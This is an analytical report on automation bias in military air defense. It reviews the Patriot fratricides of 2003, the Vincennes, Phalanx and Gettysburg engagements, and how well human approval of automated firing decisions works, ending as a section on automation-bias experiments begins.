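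## What official reviews found in the Patriot force

The inquiries into the two shootdowns concentrated on the nights they happened. Two other groups studied the Patriot force as a whole: a team at the Army Research Laboratory led by John Hawley, and a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense. Both looked beyond the crews' actions to how the Army had designed Patriot, trained soldiers to use it and decided how much to leave to the computer.

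### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked in an email how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He thought Patriot operators trusted the automation absolutely and were not taking in what was on their screens. The laboratory named its study the Patriot Vigilance project after his complaint, but the team eventually put little of the blame on inattentive operators.

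Through the summer and fall of 2004, the team read the inquiry files, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. According to Hawley, Vane wanted to know how the force had reached a point where the shootdowns were "almost inevitable." He did not want another reconstruction of them. His question was useful, but it assumed that the shootdowns had been hard to avoid.

The first cause in the team's model is what it called undisciplined automation. Designers automated the functions they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Patriot was known to misclassify tracks, and the developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could.

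After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut both crew training and the experience it required of crews, as Hawley later wrote. Inexperienced soldiers filled key positions in the battery's control van and the battalion's command center. Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up their equipment, by repeating a routine until they had mastered it. Units then graded them on the same routines, so good scores convinced crews and commanders that the crews were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticized these "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. According to the model, automation bias was already widespread among the crews when the 2003 Iraq War began.

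This account is plausible, but the team worked backward from two accidents, so it cannot establish which of these conditions were necessary. Alpha Battery's officers belonged to the same force and culture, yet they held their fire on the second F/A-18. A stronger test would have compared how crews with more and less experience handled the same ambiguous tracks.

Hawley was also not a neutral investigator. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and he told his director that the shootdowns did not surprise him. A warrant officer from the Army's investigating team later told him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened." A correct prediction is evidence for his theory, but he may also have been quick to see it confirmed in the files. Those files are classified, and much of what the public knows of the Army board's criticism comes from phrases that Hawley chose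 to quote.

Hawley's account is more credible because the evidence of misclassification came from tests before the war, not from hindsight, and because he also criticized his own profession. His team reviewed some 20 years of the Army's human-factors reports on Patriot and found many comments on controls and displays but no discussion of whether operators could still supervise the system. Evaluators had usually dismissed operators' difficulties as isolated training problems that the Army could fix later, but it rarely did.

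### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army, Air Force investigators, Raytheon and IFF specialists. Its full report is classified, but a short published summary, *Patriot System Performance* (Defense Science Board, 2005), names three shortfalls.

The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly." The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. The second was the lack of a shared air picture. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and radar aircraft could not reliably exchange tracks or tell which tracks referred to the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone." The third was Patriot's operating philosophy and the procedures, displays and software that went with it. The system ran largely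 automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

The summary does not match these shortfalls to particular shootdowns. The inquiries' findings and later accounts suggest how much difference correcting each one would have made:

| Shortfall | Would correcting it have saved the Tornado? | Would correcting it have saved the F/A-18? |
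|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 IFF | Yes, according to the British board | Probably not, if Patriot did not query tracks it had classified as missiles |
| Shared air picture | Probably | Only if it had included evidence from other kinds of sensors |
| Operating philosophy | Perhaps, if the crew had learned to doubt classifications | Yes, if the battalion's director meant only to prepare, as Hawley believes |

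In the war, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but this restriction did not protect either of the two aircraft, because it relied on the computer to identify missiles correctly.

The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major system actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended fixing Mode 4 and giving aircraft safe return corridors. Hawley quotes the full report as also recommending that crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises they haven't been briefed on.

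A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. Even if it had, the complaint was that the design and the way crews used it did not fit the conditions in Iraq. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, said operators could probably have more say without slowing the process much. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, worried that the Pentagon might overreact and slow future operations. Spring had a point, since crews had followed the same operating philosophy in Iraq, where the task force judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success.

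The task force and Hawley's team reached similar conclusions, but both relied on the Army's records and investigators. The task force finished its work before Hawley's team had done most of its reading, so it did not simply adopt the team's findings. The task force also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of failure. Its members could see classified material, so secrecy is not the only reason the causes remain uncertain.

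### When a crew's approval adds nothing

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the crew has to approve every shot. Requiring approval helps only if the crew is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

| Who decides | Friendly aircraft fired on | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
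| Nobody (automatic mode) | 10 | 0 |
| A crew that approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| A crew that rejects one in ten at random | 9 | 10 |
| A crew that can usually tell the difference | 2 | 2 |

The second crew gets the same result as automatic mode, but more slowly. The third crew is more skeptical but no better informed, so it saves one aircraft and lets ten missiles through. Telling crews to trust the system less will therefore not help much unless they also have a way to recognize its mistakes.

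Hawley's statement is slightly overstated, because in semi-automatic mode a confused or distracted crew that does nothing still holds fire. A poorly trained crew may also have time to ask someone better informed. But he is right about a crew that has learned to approve quickly and has no information of its own.

He became less hopeful about training. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he argued that Patriot operators needed real expertise, and that even becoming competent takes several years of full-time work. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. He wrote that people are poor at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens and at keeping track of a situation they are not controlling. He called it unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

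Despite such doubts about automatic fire, Hawley thinks that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. At Bertuccelli's minimum of 10 seconds per target, an officer facing 12 missiles in one minute could check only six. In such an attack, an operator who distrusts the system and insists on checking every track could do as much harm as one who trusts it too much.

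Hawley describes Patriot as being in a "dangerous middle ground," neither reliable enough to run alone nor easy enough for people to supervise. Using automatic mode for missile salvos and human judgment for everything else would not fully solve this problem. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, and the computer would still have to decide which was which. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, train on hard cases, and use equipment that its developers have revised with operators' help. He offers these as ways to reduce mistakes, but he still expects accidents.

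### Similar failures in a later test

The Army's main technical response was a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6, which was meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley's team evaluated how soldiers performed with it in a 2006 operational test. The Army also used the test to try out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. This larger team would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's van if it showed that it understood the situation better and could still decide in time.

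The unit completed its scheduled training before the test, but individuals and crews did not reach the required standard. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were "still all-too-frequent." These problems resembled the 2003 failures that killed three people, even though the test took place three years later and used software intended to prevent such failures.

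The test is better evidence than the causal model because the team could watch crews make mistakes instead of reconstructing them afterward. It is still unclear whether bad software or bad preparation caused those mistakes. Hawley warned that when soldiers in a test have too little training, nobody can tell whether a poor result is due to them or to the system. Test planners also rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, so the crews might have done worse under the original plan. Hawley gives no count of the mistaken engagements, so their rate cannot be compared with the rate in Iraq.

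He reports "enormous pressure" to approve the software on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. The request to release it took little account of the human-performance findings, even though the Army's own evaluators had concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. The Army's procedures made these findings easy to ignore. When a test reveals a hardware fault, the program manager must submit a plan to correct it, and an evaluator monitors progress. But the evaluator judged that he had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

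In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a different explanation of why known flaws survive. He blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which a contractor works through requirements, design and construction in sequence, and operators try the product only near the end, when correcting a basic mistake costs too much. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

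Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have greatly reduced the risk in 2003, because they would have had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to base that decision on. This is a fair objection to any reform based mainly on training. Alpha Battery's officers did doubt the computer, but they had more time, so their case is only a partial counterexample.

Ding's theory and Hawley's overlap more than they compete, and Ding's evidence on Patriot comes largely from Hawley. Ding's one example of software that operators helped improve while using it is a planning tool for the 2021 Kabul airlift. The tool performed well, but it did not make firing decisions.

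### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army manages Patriot and the Navy manages Aegis, two systems with very similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and her coauthors conclude that the Army's organization favored the system's decisions, while the Navy's favored human decisions.

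A Patriot van held two operators, while Scharre described an Aegis watch of ten or twelve people. It is harder to tell how much the crews differed in experience. Hawley found that routine transfers and the demands of two wars kept Patriot soldiers from staying in one job long enough to become proficient. Galluch's long career on Aegis ships doesn't help with the comparison, because a captain should be compared with a Patriot battalion commander. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how long operators in either service stay in their jobs.

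Their evidence for the Navy's skepticism includes a 1991 training manual, which warns sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction and urges them to get more aircraft to examine the contact. But the same passage says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Patriot's software also counted a missing reply against an aircraft, so a service that leaves the decision to people may still give them a rule as crude as the computer's.

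Aegis crews seem to get better feedback on their rules because they can test their doctrine statements against real traffic. Patriot crews in 2003 could not even practice on the false missile tracks they had been seeing.

The Navy's advantage did not extend to the original design of Aegis. An engineer who worked on it told Ding that the contractor sent the Navy its software requirements and got only one meeting of a few hours in response. Government auditors later found that crews in Aegis sea tests could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of threat in the next attack. Tests this predictable provide little evidence of how a crew would treat an unexpected airliner.

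The Navy has also made mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner. The comparison with the Navy supports larger crews and more practice with their own rules. It does not prove that the Navy's approach causes fewer mistakes, because the Army and Navy defend against different threats in different surroundings, and nobody has published an error rate for either.

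### Changes since 2003

The most direct change was a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby. With it, launchers can stay ready, but an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. An order like the one on 2 April 2003 would no longer cause a launch. The control restores a human decision at the right point, though by Hawley's argument the value of that decision depends on how well the crew can question the track.

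Training changed less. The Army began to include incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught soldiers how to check the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the Army's most important reform was accepting that the system could be wrong. His team worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration course built around deliberate practice, in which experts coach soldiers through progressively harder problems. The results were positive, and units were able to buy the additional training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more than the equipment.

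In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's testing director, who had found after a more recent test that Patriot again required more expertise than Army training provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not substantially longer and that soldiers still left their jobs too soon. He also wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script. He again gave no numbers, so it is unclear whether these incidents had become rarer.

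The Defense Science Board had expected the Army to replace Patriot gradually with a system called MEADS by about 2015. That did not happen, and the Army instead developed the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) to connect equipment that had previously worked separately. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes a network that joins operations centers, Patriot radars and launchers, and Sentinel air-surveillance radars.

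IBCS addresses the Board's second shortfall, the isolation of individual batteries. It could also help with false tracks like the one suspected in the F/A-18 shootdown. Interference between two Patriot radars is less likely to produce the same false missile on a Sentinel radar, so the crew would have more reason to doubt it. But this benefit depends on the sensors making different mistakes. If the network's software combines their data wrongly, every connected unit may receive the same wrong track, and agreement among the crews would again be little evidence that the track is real.

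Army soldiers operated IBCS in a ten-month initial operational test (Shephard Media, *Northrop Grumman IBCS air and missile defence system complete key test phase*). In August 2025, in the first live firing with production hardware, IBCS tracked and classified a simulated air-breathing target (an aircraft or cruise missile) (EDR Magazine, *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test*, 2025). A follow-on operational test ended on 2 October 2025 with the engagement of two maneuvering cruise missiles (Pierce, *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, 2025). More live firings followed in April 2026. In a July 2026 press release, the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, reported that IBCS had completed 34 consecutive successful flight tests, was in full-rate production and was operational in Poland (WebWire, *Tested and Trusted*).

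The same release credits IBCS with "preventing fratricide," but the tests it describes do not support that claim. A flight test measures whether the system can destroy a designated target. To measure fratricide, testers would have to mix in friendly aircraft, some with failed transponders, and count how many the crews engaged. The Pentagon's testing office recommended something similar for Patriot in 2005. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* called for more simulators that could present a battalion with realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft, and for tests during large joint exercises.

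The longer operational tests of IBCS may have included such traffic, but a count of successful intercepts would not show how the crews handled it. The results for the new radar that will feed IBCS are also classified. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* lists a classified assessment from April 2025 and another classified report planned after further testing in 2026.

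## Mistaken engagements by other air defense crews and systems

In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer displayed a missile that did not exist, and people believed it. In 1988, the computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes tracked an airliner correctly, but the crew shot the plane down anyway. Phalanx guns have hit friendly ships and a friendly aircraft with less human involvement. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on its own carrier's jets after both its equipment and its crew had failed. These cases differ in how much of the decision was automated, so they help separate the faults of a firing rule from the faults of the people supervising it.

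### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is unusually good evidence because the ship had recorded its radar data and many of its operators' button presses. Engineers could therefore compare the computer's track with what the crew remembered.

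| | The computer's track | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3, which civil aircraft use | Mode 2, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet (4,100 m) at impact | Descending in the last minute |
| Speed | 371 to 385 knots over the last 16 nautical miles | Increasing, and 445 knots in the ship's own report afterward |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its center | Off the center line and turning to attack |

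The false IFF reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. When the identification supervisor first selected the track, he set his equipment to query the area around the airfield. He left it there for almost 90 seconds, and the query area did not move with the airliner. Unusual air conditions were carrying signals farther than normal that day, so an aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor typed that label onto the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. The main computer never attached the Mode 2 reply to the airliner's track.

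One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The sailor who compiled the air picture repeatedly called out a falling altitude, and was yelling by the end, although his console would have shown a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was sure he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed on the reports without checking his own console, and the large screens could not display altitude.

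People made every decision to fire. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, Rogers told his superior in Bahrain that he would engage at 20 unless it turned away. The superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. He made his decision in the last minute and turned the firing key. The missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order before pressing the button, and the first missile left when the Airbus was 10 nautical miles (19 km) away. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode at the time, but the crew had a "hold fire" on it.

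According to Fogarty, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to shoot. Much of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment around the control room. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, was under less pressure. Two of its sailors thought the same track was a pilgrim flight, and the frigate's captain judged it no threat, but his decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

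The Vincennes and the Sides also radioed warnings. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency, and he found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. Rogers took the silence as a sign of hostility. Like a missing IFF reply, it was weak evidence, because a busy airline crew and an attacker would both have failed to answer.

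His recent experience suggested the same thing. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control center in a single week that July, but crews chose not to challenge most airliners because they flew high and were easy to recognize. A crew could therefore easily learn from its challenges that an aircraft worth challenging was almost always military.

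Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired even without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile." Crowe meant this as a defense of Rogers. But an operator following standing procedure had given the airliner nearly the same label as soon as it crossed the coast. If Crowe was right, that label, a closing course and radio silence were almost enough for Rogers to fire, and the false reports were not the main problem.

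Fogarty found no negligence, and Crowe called the shootdown a regrettable accident. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air defense adviser, but the Secretary of Defense ordered him to withdraw it.

### Would a firing rule have spared the airliner?

Scharre has argued that well-written Aegis doctrine would have held fire on Flight 655. Fogarty's report gives him some support. Fogarty concluded that Aegis worked as designed, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's information. But even with accurate data, whether a rule would have held fire depends on the conditions it contains.

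A hypothetical rule might fire on any track that is closing on the ship, is within 20 nautical miles, and has sent no friendly military reply. The airliner meets all three conditions. The table shows what happens when the crew adds one more.

| Fire only if the track is also ... | Flight 655 | What the condition costs |
|---|---|---|
| below 150 m | Holds fire | No defense against aircraft at medium height |
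| descending | Holds fire | Spares an attacker that releases its weapon in level flight |
| sending no Mode 3 reply | Holds fire | Spares a military aircraft that uses civil codes |
| labeled "assumed enemy" or worse | Fires | The rule inherits the crew's mistake |
| below 25,000 feet | Fires | The rule hits airliners on short flights |

Scharre's claim is strongest for a rule against sea-skimming missiles, the kind of threat for which a captain is most likely to allow automatic fire. Such a rule would never have matched an airliner at 13,500 feet. But the crew feared an air attack. According to the report, Iran had Maverick missiles, which an aircraft can launch from up to 13 nautical miles away, and its military aircraft sometimes sent civil IFF replies and flew along commercial routes. A captain who wanted automatic protection against these aircraft would have had good reasons to leave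 out the conditions that would have spared the airliner.

An exemption for airways would also have been costly, because they covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters.

The 25,000-foot limit comes from the investigation itself. Fogarty recommended telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it flew above that height. Small aircraft that could not fly that high were to announce themselves by radio. Flight 655 was assigned 14,000 feet for its short trip, so it would have remained under suspicion even under the rule Fogarty proposed after investigating the shootdown. Crist rejected the proposal, preferring to raise such matters through the international civil aviation body.

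Rogers could also have fired by hand even if a rule had held fire. The rule would have saved the airliner only if he had taken the computer's inaction as evidence that the target was harmless, while several of his sailors were telling him it was a threat.

Nobody outside the Navy can check the claim against the ship's actual rules, because the "Combat Systems Doctrine" section of the public report is blank.

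Fogarty's practical recommendations dealt more with the information that reached the captain than with the firing logic. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF query area follow a selected track. He also suggested exercises in which some of the incoming drones would fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers, to test whether a crew could hold fire.

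### Phalanx guns that hit the wrong target

The Phalanx gun selects targets mainly by their motion and does not recognize IFF replies, so its crew has much less to misunderstand. Its accidents have occurred when these simple tests were wrong for the situation.

On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles toward the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of reflective strips that confuse a missile's radar. A Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, locked onto the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed no one. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down one of the Iraqi missiles.

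A later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War described the Jarrett's gun as in its automatic target-acquisition mode. Strictly, this phrase refers only to finding a target, but the account mentions no order to shoot, so the gun probably fired by itself. It is less clear why the chaff qualified as a target, since chaff drifting on the wind should be too slow to pass a minimum-speed test. The crew may have set the limit low, or the radar may have picked up the chaff while it was still moving fast from the launch. In either case, the crew had put the gun in automatic with a friendly ship in range, during a missile attack in which leaving it off would also have been dangerous.

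The gun's tests of a target's motion do not cover what lies behind it. The bullets carry far beyond the gun's effective range of about 1.5 km, and the Missouri was at least twice that distance away. A similar accident had happened in October 1989, when the cargo ship USS El Paso was practicing against a drone off the American east coast. Its Phalanx hit the drone, then engaged it again as it fell toward the sea, and some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. The gun was aiming at its intended target, so to prevent the accident the crew would have had to restrict the directions in which it could fire, or stop it once the drone was falling.

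During an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected and survived. Accounts differ on whether the gun's radar locked onto the aircraft from the start or first acquired the target and then moved up the tow cable. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range.

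The officer authorized firing at the towed target, but the gun then tracked something else. It had no way to represent the officer's choice of target. Its radar registered the aircraft and the towed target only as moving objects, and the aircraft would have passed the same tests as the target. The officer could make the order safe only by waiting until the target was the only object within range.

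In all three accidents, the crew made the important decision before the gun fired: when to use automatic mode, where to point the gun or when to release it. Once it was shooting, a person had at most a few seconds to notice the mistake. Crew error and automatic engagement therefore both explain these accidents, because people used the gun where its tests could not tell a friend from a target, and it fired as those tests allowed.

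### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Gettysburg shootdown has more in common with the Vincennes, although this time the equipment was also at fault. The cruiser commanded air defense for the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December, hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen, Houthi forces responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg then fired two missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, its pilot recalls in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

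Several things made it harder to recognize the jets as friendly. According to Air Force Times, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. TWZ reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter was landing and restored it only shortly before the engagements, and that a radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar. A jet that had been on the screen earlier could therefore have reappeared as a new track, without the old track's identification.

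Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes such a loss in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. By his account, at least one operator had received a correct encrypted reply from the first jet. When the radar detected the jet again after the helicopter operations, someone identified it as an incoming missile.

The ship's faulty IFF sometimes displayed old replies, did not display encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with tracks from the network the ships use to share radar data. The sailors on watch did not know the system was malfunctioning that night, so they would have attributed the absence of a friendly reply to the jets rather than to their own equipment.

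Eyer writes that before any missile shot, the system automatically sends a Mode 5 query, and it will not fire at a target that answers correctly. This safeguard should have saved both jets, but according to Eyer, faulty software was holding up three kinds of messages inside the computer: Mode 5 replies, identification reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the operators who analyze radar emissions. One of those operators had recognized the jet from its radar and reported it by pressing a button, but that report was held up too.

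If Eyer is right, the safeguard took effect only when a message arrived, so a lost message left it off. Patriot's IFF check before launch had the same weakness, because the 1987 software skipped the check when the battery's equipment was down. The three sources of identification were also less independent than they looked, because their messages all passed through the same computer.

Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. Later reporting supports part of his account, since Navy officials told reporters that they had found IFF software problems across the fleet and were correcting them. He also calls the engagement "inevitable," but investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic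 night* (2025). Eyer and the investigators could both be partly right, since a crew can still get information by radio when its computer hides three kinds of evidence.

The captain made the decision to fire, which the investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent." Their report was released with heavy redactions, and no public account of it gives the Aegis setting in use, which can't be inferred from the captain's decision. Eyer writes that, with the group under attack, ships had orders to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. This matches the "free" weapons control status, under which a lost IFF reply can be enough to permit a shot in any mode.

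The people who could have overruled the captain also failed to do so. After the first shot, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The second missile left within about a minute of the first, so even a prompt order might have protected only the second jet. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the second shot. Eyer says someone on the carrier announced that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

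In this chain of command, as in the supervision of an automatic weapon, an action went ahead unless a senior objected. It failed because the seniors had only seconds to notice a mistake, be sure of it and object, which is a familiar problem with this kind of supervision. Training together might have helped, as the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

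Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Fogarty had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the Vincennes, where the crew believed each other instead of the computer, which was right. Telling crews to trust the system more would have helped in 1988 but done harm in 2024. The Vincennes crew needed to check the height on a console, and the Gettysburg crew needed to know whether its IFF was working.

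### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, friendly forces shot down three U.S. Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defenses had hit the jets, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also calls the incident Kuwaiti friendly fire. Neither description establishes whether a missile battery or an aircraft shot them down.

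The best public evidence suggests that an aircraft was responsible. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that specialists who studied images of the incident concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. It is still unclear who hit the other two. A fighter pilot's mistake is not evidence about a ground battery's firing rules, so the incident does not belong in a comparison of such rules unless investigators find that a battery was involved.

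### The cases side by side

The table adds the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to the cases above.

| Case | Mode | Wrong input | Human decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Humans fired | Crew's reports of a military IFF reply and a descent; the track itself was correct | Captain turned the firing key | 290 dead |
| USS El Paso, 1989 | Probably automatic | Falling drone treated as a continuing threat | Crew used the gun with another ship in the line of fire | One dead on USS Iwo Jima |
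| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Probably automatic | Chaff treated as a target | Crew put the gun in automatic near USS Missouri | Four hits on the Missouri, no deaths |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Human ordered fire; the gun tracked the target | Towing aircraft treated as the target | Gunnery officer gave the order too early | A-6 lost, crew survived |
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably semi-automatic | Aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile | Crew accepted the classification | Two dead |
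| F/A-18 in Iraq, 2003 | Automatic | False or misclassified ballistic missile | Battalion ordered launchers to ready | One dead |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not public | Returning jets identified as anti-ship missiles | Captain decided to engage | One jet lost, crew survived; a second narrowly missed |

Human approval does not reliably prevent mistaken engagements. People approved the shots fired by the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and probably the one fired at the Tornado. Accurate sensors do not prevent such mistakes either, since the Vincennes's sensors were accurate.

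The cases cannot show which mode is safer. Far more deaths followed manual decisions to fire than automatic fire, but crews do not choose modes at random. They tend to use automatic fire against missiles, which have nobody on board, and to decide for themselves whether to fire at aircraft. Accident rates also cannot be calculated without the number of engagements in each mode. If people approve 900 engagements and get 1 percent wrong, while automatic systems carry out 100 and get 4 percent wrong, there will be nine human accidents and four automatic ones, even though automatic fire is four times as likely to go wrong.

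A list of accidents also leaves out the occasions when someone caught the mistake. The Gettysburg targeted a third friendly aircraft that night but did not fire. A full account of why it held fire might be as useful as the account of the two shots, but Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down, Task & Purpose points out. The investigations differ in depth too. The Navy published a minute-by-minute record for the Vincennes, but the public accounts of the Phalanx accidents are mostly short, so a fault in the gun's software could easily have gone unreported.

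A list of mistaken engagements also omits failures to fire, such as the 1987 attack on USS Stark, which killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was in standby. The Fogarty report lists that attack among the things on Captain Rogers's mind when he turned the firing key aboard USS Vincennes the following year.

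## Experiments on automation bias

Accident records mostly leave out mistakes that somebody caught, so they cannot show how often operators notice that a machine is wrong. In an experiment, a researcher can make a computer aid fail on purpose, give the same task to people without the aid, and count the errors in both groups.

### Two errors, and what does not count as bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output without good reason instead of looking for and weighing other information. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An air defense operator would make this error by approving a shot at a friendly jet that the computer has labeled a missile. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not report it, such as a real missile that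 the computer has filtered out.

People without an aid also miss things because they are tired or bored. General Vane was complaining about this loss of vigilance when he criticized Patriot crews. To measure automation bias, a researcher has to compare people who have the aid with people who do the same task without it, and count only the extra misses among those who have it.

Justified trust in a good aid also produces errors. Suppose a computer's label is right 94% of the time, and an operator notices a clue that appears five times as often when the label is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the label is right drop from about 16 to 1 to about 3 to 1. An operator who only wants to be right as often as possible should still accept the label, and will be wrong about one time in four without being biased. Someone deciding whether to shoot at an aircraft might reasonably demand better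 odds because of the consequences of being wrong.

Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the operator's attitude is at fault and so encourages new training or procedures, which do not address every cause of the error.

### A flight task with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the best-known early demonstration of automation bias. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gives the full results in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the experiment, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

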